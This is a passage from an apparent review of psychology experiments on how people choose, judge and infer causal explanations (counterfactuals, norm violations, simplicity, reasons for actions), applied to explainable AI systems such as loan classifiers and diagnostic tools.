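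*Counterfactual thinking about controllable events* (McCloy and Byrne, 2000) found that people mentally undo controllable actions more often when the actions seem inappropriate, whether the outcome is good or bad. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) wrote stories with a cause and an enabler (a condition that lets the cause take effect) and varied which of them somebody could control. When only one was controllable, participants mentally undid that one more often, whether it was the cause or the enabler.

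Hilton and colleagues studied deliberate acts in chains of events, where one event creates the opportunity for the next. In one story, again from Miller's review, a car has an accident on an icy road. Depending on the version, the water that froze came from someone spraying the road on purpose, someone wetting it by accident, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, then the accidental one, then the storm. When both events in a chain were of the same type, such as two natural events, participants had little preference for the later one. A program that traces causes backwards therefore needs information about which events were human choices in order to stop where people would, and a causal model does not normally include that information.

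### Imagining an alternative and naming a cause

The event people name as a cause can differ from the one they undo in "if only" thoughts, so the results on undoing do not carry over directly to naming causes. Byrne (2016), in *Counterfactual Thought*, reviews experiments with a version of the Mr Jones story in which a drunk driver swerves into his car. People identify the drunk driver as the cause, but their "if only" thoughts are about the unusual route. According to Byrne, people name strong causes that go together with the outcome, whereas their "if only" thoughts focus on an enabling condition whose removal would have prevented it. A counterfactual explanation from an XAI method shows users what would have prevented the output, but someone who asked why it happened may have wanted a strong cause instead.

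Still, when people judge whether something caused an event, they do seem to imagine what would have happened without it. In another study that Byrne describes, a runner takes a painkiller, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses her race. People thought the painkiller was more of a cause if a different drug would have had no side effects than if it would also have tired her.

In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues looked for direct evidence of such imagining. Their participants watched 18 clips in which billiard ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. Ten judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it, and ten judged whether B would have gone through without A. Another ten judged only the outcome, for example whether B had gone through the middle of the gate. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

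Before the balls collided, the people judging causes directed 23 per cent of their eye movements to the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 22 per cent for the people asked the explicit counterfactual question and 6 per cent for those judging the outcome. Nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to the people judging causes. They looked along the imagined path more often when B would have only just gone in or only just missed, which is when it is hardest to work out where B would have gone. The counterfactual group's ratings also closely predicted their causal ratings (r = .92).

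Gerstenberg and colleagues kept only the ten people in each group with the least missing eye data, so the groups were very small. An eye movement before a collision could also reflect a prediction rather than a thought about what might have been. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024), in *Looking at Mental Images*, avoided the second problem by having participants play a ball-shooting game and then think back over it while looking at a blank screen. When participants considered what had caused the outcome, their eyes moved in ways that fitted an imagined alternative.

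People can do this with billiard balls because they have a good sense of how balls move. Users of a credit model don't have a similar sense of how it would respond to a different application, which is a reason for the system to work out the alternative outcome for them.

### Broken rules

People also see an action as abnormal if it isn't allowed, even when it is common. Icard and colleagues describe a series of studies about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Readers tend to say that the professor caused the problem. In a 2015 study, Phillips and colleagues changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too. Readers were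 then significantly less inclined to name the professor as the cause, although the professors' habits were the same.

Roxborough and Cumby (2009) separated what is usual from what is allowed. In their version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were forbidden to but always did. Readers on the whole still named the professor as the cause. Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also made opposing judgments about what the people who performed these acts had caused.

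A program can learn from data how often something happens, but a designer would have to tell it what is allowed. If users disagree about the rules, no single choice of cause will seem natural to all of them.

### When either cause would have been enough

The receptionist's problem needed both pens to go. Icard and colleagues predicted that the preference for the abnormal cause would reverse if either cause alone had been enough. They suppose that people judge a cause by imagining the situation repeatedly. When they imagine it without the cause, they check whether the outcome disappears if everything else stays as it was (necessity). When they imagine it with the cause, they check whether the outcome follows even if other things vary (sufficiency). People imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones, which gives

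strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Suppose two balls roll towards barriers, one with a 20 per cent chance of getting through and the other with an 80 per cent chance. Both get through and hit a third ball, which moves. If it takes two hits to move the third ball, each hit was necessary, but each is sufficient only when the other ball also gets through. The unlikely ball's strength is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the likely ball's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If one hit is enough, neither was necessary and each was sufficient, so the unlikely ball's strength is 0.2 and the likely ball's is 0.8.

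Icard and colleagues tested the prediction with two online experiments of four stories each. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter an office at the same time and set off a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to be there. The versions of the story differ in whether Billy is too, and in whether the detector reacts to one person or only to two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy had caused it to go off. The second experiment used unlikely events in place of broken rules. Excluding people who misread the stories, the first experiment had 426 participants and the second had 370. The table gives the average ratings.

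| Type of norm | How the causes combine | Norm broken | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is allowed | Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| What is allowed | Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| What is usual | Both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| What is usual | Either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared for both kinds of norm, though it was smaller than the effect it reverses. A desire to blame rule-breakers does not easily explain the reversal, because Billy is just as much in the wrong when one person is enough to set off the detector. Icard and colleagues do not rule out that blame has some influence. When both causes were needed, breaking a rule raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people dislike crediting wrongdoers with good results.

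How normal one cause is also affects how people rate the other. In a 2015 study by Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a set number. People were less likely to say he won because of the coin when the dice had to beat 11 than when they had to beat 2. The difference disappeared when either success was enough to win. *Normality and actual causal strength* derives this pattern from the formula above. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a later study with 1,008 participants, supported two further predictions, including that breaking a rule raises a person's rating as a cause more if the other person breaks a rule too.

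These successes do not show that people sample imagined cases in this way, because the communication model of Harding and colleagues predicts the same reversal based on what would be useful to a listener.

### What listeners infer from the cause named

If speakers choose causes systematically, a listener can use the choice to infer things the speaker didn't say. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg's *Inference From Explanation* (2022) gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was the subject she was bad at.

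Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences with animations of balls and barriers and of the office with the motion detector. Participants first chose a cause themselves. In an experiment with 154 people, 89 per cent chose the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and 32 per cent when either was enough, which replicates the reversal without written stories. They then learned which cause an imaginary participant had chosen and guessed whether it was the abnormal one. On a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), the average guess was 85 when both causes were needed and 41, close to "unsure", when either was enough.

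In another experiment, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal and had to guess how the causes combined. This time 87 per cent had chosen the abnormal cause themselves when both were needed, and 33 per cent when either was enough. If both arrangements are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that both causes were needed, once Ben has named the abnormal one:

(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

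Participants' average answer was 74 out of 100. When Ben named the normal cause, the average was 27. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 as the prediction for that case, but the rule yields 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants were therefore more cautious than the rule predicts.

The averages also hide differences between people. Only 80 of the 143 made the predicted switch from the abnormal to the normal cause. Another 44 chose the abnormal cause both times, and 16 chose the normal one both times. These people drew weaker conclusions from Ben's choice.

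People also draw inferences from other people's counterfactual thoughts. In *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022), participants judged a past event to be more recent for a person if they were told that the person had imagined it turning out differently.

Users may well interpret a program's explanations the same way, though Ben, the speaker in these experiments, was presented as a person. An applicant told that the bank refused her "because of your recent defaults" could conclude that few applicants have defaults and that hers mattered only in combination with something else. If the program just names the feature with the highest SHAP score, she has no grounds for either conclusion.

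### Guessing what the questioner has in mind

To name the right cause, an explainer has to know the foil, the alternative that the asker has in mind. Willie Sutton's answer about banks shows how easily an explainer can mistake it. Miller suggested inferring the foil from what would normally have happened, while Lipton's view suggests an alternative that resembles the fact. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) compared these ideas with a third, that once listeners know the outcome, they think about what could have happened instead.

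They wrote five scenarios with three variations each, giving 15 vignettes, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group of participants chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. The other three groups never saw the why-question and chose among three matching events:

- "What do you think could happen next?" (before they knew what Sally did)
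- "What do you think is closest to what happened?"
- "What do you think could have happened instead?"

For each of the 45 options, Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often people chose it as the foil with how often the other groups chose it. The correlation was .58 for what could happen next, .62 for closeness and .82 for what could have happened instead. The last measure alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two raised this only to 72 per cent. What could have happened instead was also the best predictor in a second analysis, which used people's individual choices instead of percentages. In that analysis, predictions from what could happen next did worse than treating all three options as equally likely.

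One variation of the window story suggests why the outcome matters. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before Sally opens the window, a reader might expect Frank to act. Afterwards, the reader can infer that Sally was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, so the most likely alternative is that she would have turned on the air conditioning.

The result is plausible, but the best predictor, "What could have happened instead?", is close to a request for a foil, so a strong correlation is not surprising. Answers to this question also correlated at .86 with answers about what could happen next, which makes the two hard to separate. Participants had to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did, so they did not have to judge what the other person knew, as real explainers do.

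Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models, 50 times each, and allowed them to answer only with the letter of an option. For each model they counted the vignettes in which its most frequent choice of foil was also people's most frequent choice:

| Model | Matches out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Random choice among three options would produce about five matches, so the two larger models did fairly well and the two smaller ones poorly. But on a measure that compares the full spread of answers, even Llama was further from people (1.65, where lower is better) than a program that chose each option equally often would be (1.10). Two halves of the human sample scored 0.86 against each other. The models likely scored worse because they tend to repeat one answer where people are divided. For GPT-5.2 and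 Llama, the best of the three predictors was again what could have happened instead, but it explained much less than it did for people. For Qwen it explained almost nothing.

Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. The four models are no longer among the newest, and none could reason before answering, so current models may do better. In any case, stating the foil adds only a few words to the question.

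### What the stories leave out

Vignettes let researchers control which events are unusual and how they combine, and they give participants this information, which people who use an AI system usually lack. Most of the experiments also made participants choose from a fixed set of answers. Someone who has to choose between ball A and ball B cannot say "both", although that might be the more natural reply. Kahneman and Tversky let people write their own answers, but all the participants were students at the University of British Columbia. Most later studies recruited paid volunteers online in the United States. Kirfel and colleagues excluded between a quarter and a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

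People also imagine different alternatives to an event when they read about it than when they experience or watch it. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) reports studies in which someone chooses the harder of two tasks and fails. Readers imagined that the person had picked the easier task, while people who attempted the task or watched someone attempt it imagined other ways of solving it. A loan applicant who is refused is in the position of the person who failed, so experiments that use written stories may be a poor guide to the alternatives she imagines.

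In other respects, people responded to real events much as they did to the stories. Davis and colleagues (1995) interviewed people who had lost a relative in a car accident. Some of the accidents involved a drunk driver, but none of the bereaved reported imagining events without that driver. Many thought about what they themselves could have done differently.

The finding with the firmest support is that people prefer to name the abnormal cause when both causes are needed for the outcome. It has appeared with broken rules and unlikely events, and in written stories and animations. The reversal of this preference has also held up in more than one laboratory task, but several of the studies share authors.

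### A rule for choosing among a classifier's features

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses applicants who have both a low income and recent defaults. Six in ten applicants have a low income and one in ten has recent defaults. An applicant with both asks why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it (the foil).

A program that imitates how people explain events would change each feature separately and run the classifier again. In this case, either change would get the applicant the loan, so the rejection depended on both features, and the program should name her defaults because they are rarer than her income level. If the two features are independent, the formula of Icard and colleagues gives the defaults a causal strength of 0.96 and the income 0.46.

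If the bank instead refuses anyone with either problem, the strengths are 0.1 for the defaults and 0.6 for the income, so a program that imitates people would name the income. That is bad advice, since fixing only one problem would not get her the loan. In this case the program should name both problems rather than imitate people.

Even the first half of the rule requires the designer to decide which group to count, a choice that the experiments made for their participants. Defaults are rare among all applicants but may be common among those the bank refuses. The findings on controllable actions suggest that the program should also prefer features the applicant can change. If the classifier also used her age, a program with that preference would tell her about her income and leave out her age, even if her age had made the difference.

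## Experiments on which explanations people judge to be good

A bank's program can test which features mattered by changing them and rerunning the classifier, but a doctor can't do that with a patient. Several diseases may fit the same symptoms, and the doctor has to decide which explanation to believe before giving it to anyone. AI systems that diagnose illnesses or mechanical faults also have to select one of several possible explanations. Psychologists study this choice by giving people competing explanations and asking which is the most satisfying or the most probable.

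### Coherence, simplicity and generality

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 1989 that people accept the explanation that fits best with everything else they believe. The seven principles of his theory of explanatory coherence imply that, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it is simpler (cites fewer causes) and more general (covers more of the facts). *Evaluating Explanations in Law, Science, and Everyday Life* reviews the theory and a computer model of it, a small neural network that simulates cases of scientific and legal reasoning. Each claim is a node in the network. Claims that support each other raise each other's activation, and claims that contradict each other lower it. If it takes several hypotheses to explain one fact, they share the support that the fact provides. The program accepts the claims that are still active when the activations stop changing.

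In 1993, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested whether people prefer simple and general explanations. In one of their stories, Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Some participants read an explanation for only one symptom, such as that she has stopped exercising. Others read that she is pregnant, which explains all three. A third group read that she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has a stomach virus. Participants rated pregnancy as a better and more probable explanation than the three causes together. They also preferred explanations that covered more symptoms.

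Thagard's network would favour the pregnancy because all three symptoms support it, while only one supports each of the other causes. But Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that participants may simply have chosen the likelier explanation, since three separate problems at once are less likely than any one of them. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each cause was, and in every story the product of the three probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause.

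David Lagnado tried to separate simplicity from probability in 1994 by telling people how probable each explanation was. Participants followed the probabilities and showed no preference for the simpler explanation. But all 20 were computer science graduate students, and each saw the same problem with several sets of numbers, which made the purpose fairly obvious.

### One disease or two

Lombrozo used invented diseases so that medical knowledge would not influence the answers. Participants read about an alien, Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two others each cause one of them. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Other participants chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92 per cent picked the more common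 one.

In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, but had to work out how likely an alien was to have two at once. In the third, 108 students watched screens of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease and never saw the totals. The table shows how many chose the single disease.

| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Numbers on paper | Cases on a screen |
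|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 : 3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 41% |

Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, but about four in ten still chose it when the pair was ten times as likely. In the second experiment, the group behaved as if it used the probabilities correctly but initially believed the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The bias was smaller in the third experiment, with a factor of about two. Each percentage comes from only 18 or 27 students, so neither factor is precise.

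An example with more familiar numbers shows what a factor of four means. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease always causes both and affects 1 person in 1,000. Two other diseases always cause one symptom each, affect 1 person in 20 each, and occur independently. The probability of having both is

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

which is 2.5 times as high as 1/1,000. If nothing else causes these symptoms, the pair is the right diagnosis for about five patients in seven. But a group with the same bias as Lombrozo's students would favour the single disease by 4 to 2.5, so about 62 per cent would choose it.

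Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason. In the second experiment, 69 per cent of the students calculated a joint probability correctly on a separate question, and they were not significantly more likely than the other students to choose the pair.

In the third experiment, some students also remembered the single disease as more common than it was. It affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the pair was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, and those who had chosen the pair estimated 8 per cent. Lombrozo thinks the choice came first and inflated the estimate, because the error appeared only where the simple explanation was unlikely. This is plausible, but the students picked their own explanations, so the experiment can't rule out that some chose the single disease because they had already overestimated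 its frequency.

In the last experiment, Lombrozo gave one group of students the missing figure by telling them that 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment. Another group did not get the figure, but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46 per cent chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61 per cent. Telling people the joint probability therefore moved them towards the more probable explanation much more than asking them to think about likelihood did.

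### Why one cause seems likelier

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, came very close to Lombrozo's first result when they repeated her task with people recruited online. They also argued that a preference for simplicity cannot be the whole story, because a simple explanation often fits the facts less well. Suppose a plane crashes, and that failures of the landing system, the wings and the engine each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a failed landing system is 1,000 times as likely as failed wings and a failed engine together. Then it turns out that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If the crash and the smoke together have a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a failed landing system, but are certain given the other two failures, the odds become

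1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

and the complex explanation is now ten times as likely.

Johnson and colleagues propose that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. In their experiments, which asked about diseases in elves, participants thought that a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease than two. But they also thought that an elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms than an elf with the one disease that can cause both, although they had not been told this. The preference for a single disease also weakened when diseases caused their symptoms often instead of always. On a scale from −5 (strongly favouring one disease) to 5 (strongly favouring two), the average moved from −3.8 to between −3.0 and −2.5. Real diseases rarely cause their symptoms every time, so the bias may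 be weaker in practice than in Lombrozo's experiments.

People may also forget about the causes that an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, describe antique clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, while worn gears and a winding malfunction cause one each. If 80 per cent of the clocks have any given fault, independently of the others, the two explanations have these probabilities:

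- misplaced spring-plugs and neither of the other faults: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032
- both of the other faults and no misplaced spring-plugs: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

The second is four times as likely, because faults are rarely absent in these clocks. Someone who ignores the absent faults compares 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and picks the spring-plugs. In three studies with 982 people, participants' answers leaned towards the single cause, as this mistake would predict. The explanations explicitly listed the absent faults, so an AI system may not prevent the error merely by adding "and the patient does not have X". The bias shrank when a fault's absence had its own consequences in the story.

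*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* challenges the idea that people count causes when they judge explanations. Before considering the evidence, participants overestimated how likely complex explanations were, because of mathematical errors, but did not overestimate simple ones. This contradicts what Johnson and colleagues found with the elves. A bias towards the simple explanation sometimes appeared once participants took the evidence into account. It disappeared when the complex explanation was described more accessibly or when participants had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. People may therefore prefer whichever explanation is easier to process.

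### Where the preference holds

Experiments have repeatedly found that people prefer simpler explanations. The University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals* describes seven experiments that Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison ran with 2,820 people. Participants preferred simpler explanations and simpler ways of achieving a goal, and also favoured common and reliable causes.

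The preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes are arranged. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports that people count only the causes that nothing else in the explanation accounts for. An infection that leads to a second illness would count as one cause, so a long chain of events can still seem simple if it has a single starting point. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study with 544 adults, the preference was strong when one or two causes could explain two separate effects. It was modest when either one cause or two together could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

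Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note that studies with other tasks and materials have found a preference for complexity. For example, people who rated online forum answers to questions about history, law and public health gave higher ratings to those that cited more causes. In the disease experiments, one cause is enough to account for everything, but this is seldom true of a historical event and often untrue of a model with hundreds of features.

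A designer can measure the simplicity of a feature attribution by how unevenly its scores are spread. *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, uses entropy, which is lower when a few words in a text receive most of the score.

### Goals, preconditions and tasks

People sometimes prefer two causes to one even when asked about probability. John Leddo and colleagues asked how likely various explanations were for statements such as "Fred went to the restaurant". In Miller's account of the study, participants thought "Fred was hungry" more likely than "Fred had money in his pocket", and thought the two together more likely still. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, because two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. Participants may have taken "Fred was hungry" to mean that hunger was the complete explanation. In that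 case, adding the money makes the explanation more accurate. For actions that failed, participants preferred a single cause.

John McClure and Denis Hilton later found that the explanation people think most likely is not always the one they think best. Participants rated the goal and the precondition together as more probable than the goal alone, but usually chose the goal alone as the best explanation. The precondition mattered more when it was unlikely to be met, or when its absence had stopped the action. For example, a lack of money explains why Fred went home without a coffee, even though having money explains little about an ordinary visit to a restaurant.

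Adding a cause can make an event seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as more likely than a break in relations alone. The combination is less likely because it requires both events, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break. This is a risk for the story-like explanations that language models write, since each plausible detail can make the story more convincing while making it less likely to be true.

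The same explanation can also be good for one task and poor for another. Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues asked some people to work out what had caused certain traits in organisms, others to sort the organisms into groups, and others to say what the traits were for. Participants rated explanations higher when the kind of explanation matched their task. An entomologist sorting pictures would presumably want to know about an animal's form, while an engineer repairing the classifier would want to know how the program detected it.

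### Whether probabilities matter

Miller draws on several of these studies for his claim that "probabilities probably don't matter". The claim combines two questions, and the evidence differs between them.

Lombrozo's results show that people care how likely an explanation is to be true. Between two equally simple explanations, nearly everyone chose the likelier one, and the share choosing the single disease fell from 94 to 39 per cent as it became less likely relative to the alternative. Miller's summary of the study understates how sensitive people were to probability. He writes that participants who weren't told how common the diseases were chose the simpler and less likely explanation, but nothing in that version of the experiment indicated that it was less likely.

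He also relies on Hilton's argument about the Challenger disaster. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause and the faulty seals were only a probable one, yet the seals are the better explanation because the listener already knows about the oxygen. This shows that certainty is not enough to make an explanation good, but it gives no reason to prefer an unlikely explanation to a likely one when both would tell the listener something new.

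The other question is whether a statistic can serve as an explanation. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got only 50 per cent in an exam and is told that most students scored about 50 per cent. She would want to know why they did, and above all what was wrong with her own answers. He also borrows an example from John and Susan Josephson about a bag of red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" does not explain why a particular ball is red, but it does explain why someone who reached into the bag took out a red one. The examples are convincing, but they are not experimental evidence. Lombrozo's experiments did not test whether people accept a statistic in place of a cause, because the students used statistics only to choose between causes.

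Only a narrower version of Miller's claim is therefore defensible. A bank should not explain a refusal by telling the applicant that "most applicants like you are refused". But a system that offers a diagnosis should say how probable the diagnosis is, and Lombrozo's last experiment suggests that people will use the probability if they don't have to calculate it.

### What explaining does to the explainer

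In the robot experiment, explaining helped people find the rule that sorted every robot. Explaining makes people look for broad patterns, which helps only if the patterns hold. In 2013, Joseph Jay Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people categories in which the obvious pattern had exceptions. Participants who explained the examples to themselves learned the categories less well than those who did not, because they overgeneralised the pattern. Users who try to explain a credit model's decisions to themselves could make the same mistake if some decisions are exceptions to the model's usual pattern.

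Explaining also changes what people believe. Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley told participants about a psychological finding that was new to most of them. Some listed observations the finding could explain, some listed possible explanations for the finding, and some did neither. Making either list led participants to think the finding was more likely to be true, although they had received no new evidence. Participants valued the finding more if they had listed observations it could explain, and less if they had listed explanations for it.

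People overrate how well they can explain things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities or the plots of films.

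A user who feels she understands an AI system after reading its explanation may be mistaken in the same way, especially because people sometimes accept explanations that contain no information. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation worked should therefore ask her to explain the decision herself or predict the next one, rather than to rate her understanding.

### Catering to the preference or correcting it

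Miller argues that a system meant to win trust should treat simplicity, generality and coherence as at least as important as likelihood. A better reason to favor simple explanations is that they can be more likely to be true. When causes are rare and independent, one cause is usually more likely than two. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 people, who relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency. They generally combined simplicity with information about probabilities. Those who used simplicity made slower but more accurate judgments, so they were not using it only to save effort.

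One reason to correct the preference for simple explanations is that it can lead users to accept wrong answers. In the example with the two common diseases, a system that always named the single disease would be wrong about five patients in seven, and many users would still find its answer satisfying. Trust gained this way encourages overreliance, which means following an AI system's advice even when the advice is wrong. The preference is also easy to exploit. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a set of experiments with 1,312 people, found that labelling an explanation "simplest" was enough to make participants favour it more than the probabilities justified. Labels such as "most complex" did not reliably have this effect. Participants resisted the "simplest" label better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical, but a model's output seldom looks that way to a layperson. Leaving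 causes out can also make a system harder to understand. In Todd Kulesza and colleagues' tests of a music recommender, users understood the system better when its explanations were more complete.

Much of the conflict between simplicity and probability disappears if designers separate choosing an explanation from deciding how much of it to give. A system choosing between rival diagnoses should pick the most probable one, because users' preference for simplicity is not evidence about the patient. It can then leave out details the user does not need, since, as Harding and colleagues point out, a longer explanation takes more effort to understand.

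If the most likely diagnosis is a pair of diseases, the system can still make it easy to follow by explaining which disease causes which symptom. It could then add that about 25 people in 10,000 have both diseases, compared with 10 in 10,000 who have the single disease that would explain all the symptoms. Lombrozo tested this kind of comparison only with invented diseases and a small group of students, so it would need a trial with doctors and patients.

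## Studies of how people explain actions

People act for reasons, whereas a disease only has causes. When people explain something a person did on purpose, they usually talk about what that person wanted and believed. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies in which people explain real actions in their own words and researchers sort the explanations into types.

### Moving shapes

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personalities. Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, a textbook chapter, gives a typical description: "The larger triangle chased the smaller triangle out of the room."

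Heider later argued that a person with an aim differs from a physical object in that the person tries another route when one is blocked. Lombrozo illustrates this with Romeo and Juliet. Romeo would climb or knock down a wall between them, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. A delivery robot that drives round an obstacle on the pavement is more like Romeo than like the filings in this respect, which may be why people so readily describe robots as having aims.

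### Four kinds of explanation

The psychologist Bertram Malle set out the most complete account of how people explain behaviour in a 2004 book. His framework distinguishes four kinds of explanation. Suppose a courier has a parcel for number 12 and leaves it at number 14, and a delivery robot does the same.

| Kind of explanation | Courier | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Nobody was in at number 12, and she wanted to deliver the parcel that day. | It had detected nobody at number 12, and its goal was to deliver the parcel that day. |
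| Background of the reasons | She is conscientious. | Its makers designed it to avoid second trips. |
| Enabling factor | The neighbour was at home. | The neighbour's path had no steps. |
| Plain cause | Ivy hid part of the house number. | Glare on the camera hid part of the house number. |

The plain cause applies only if the courier or robot went to number 14 by mistake. The other three explanations are for a deliberate delivery, although the enabling factor explains how the delivery succeeded rather than why anyone attempted it.

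A reason explanation cites the beliefs, desires or values for which the agent acted, so it assumes that the agent was aware of them. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, give the example of saying that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she did not know he had helped, which makes no sense. A reason explanation also assumes that the agent acted rationally, choosing the action because they wanted a result and believed the action would bring it about.

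Background factors require neither assumption. In an example from Knobe and Malle (2002), Jessie punishes her son, and the explanation could be that he broke the window or that she is a tyrant. Jessie may well have thought about the window, but she surely didn't think, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son." Explanations that cite background factors, such as her being a tyrant, can make a person look less rational and less in control.

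The same words can give either a reason or a cause. "Because she wanted to do well" gives Anne's reason for studying all night. But if she was nervous about her results "because she wanted to do well", the desire merely caused the nerves, since she did not choose to be nervous. A program that explains behaviour in this way therefore needs to know whether the behaviour was deliberate, and users cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of explanation they are getting.

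Other psychologists divide explanations differently. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes seven categories, including goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, which are both types of behaviour and types of explanation. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni criticise most theories in this field for being unable to make numerical predictions. This is a limitation for designers, since Malle's framework, for example, lists the kinds of explanation a robot could give but has no equivalent of the formula Icard and colleagues use to calculate the strength of a cause.

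### What people choose to explain

Malle and Pearce put pairs of participants in a room for ten minutes to get to know each other and recorded their conversations. They then classified everything the participants explained by whether it was intentional and whether others could observe it.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Actions | Mere behaviours, such as a facial expression |
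| Unobservable | Intentional thoughts | Experiences, such as a feeling |

When people explained themselves, they explained unobservable events more than observable ones, and unintentional events more than intentional ones. When they explained the other person, they concentrated on what they could see and found intentional behaviour more relevant. Malle and Pearce attribute the difference to what each person is aware of. People notice their own feelings more than their own gestures, and they already know what they meant to do, so they are puzzled by what they did not intend.

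A robot's user sees its behavior from the outside. If a designer made the robot explain the kinds of things people explain about their own behavior, it would report many internal states and malfunctions, while the user would probably want to know why it did the things they saw it do on purpose.

Explanations also depend on whether people acted alone or together. O'Laughlin and Malle compared groups of unconnected individuals with groups that act jointly. Participants tended to explain why unconnected people had all gone to a department store by a background factor, such as a sale that day. For a group of friends in the same store, they tended to give a shared desire, such as spending the day shopping together. Participants saw more intention in joint action than in the actions of an individual, perhaps because a group has to agree on a plan before it acts. If this carries over to machines,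 people would explain the movements of a coordinated fleet of delivery robots by a common goal, and those of unconnected robots by a background factor, such as a closed road.

### Side effects and norms

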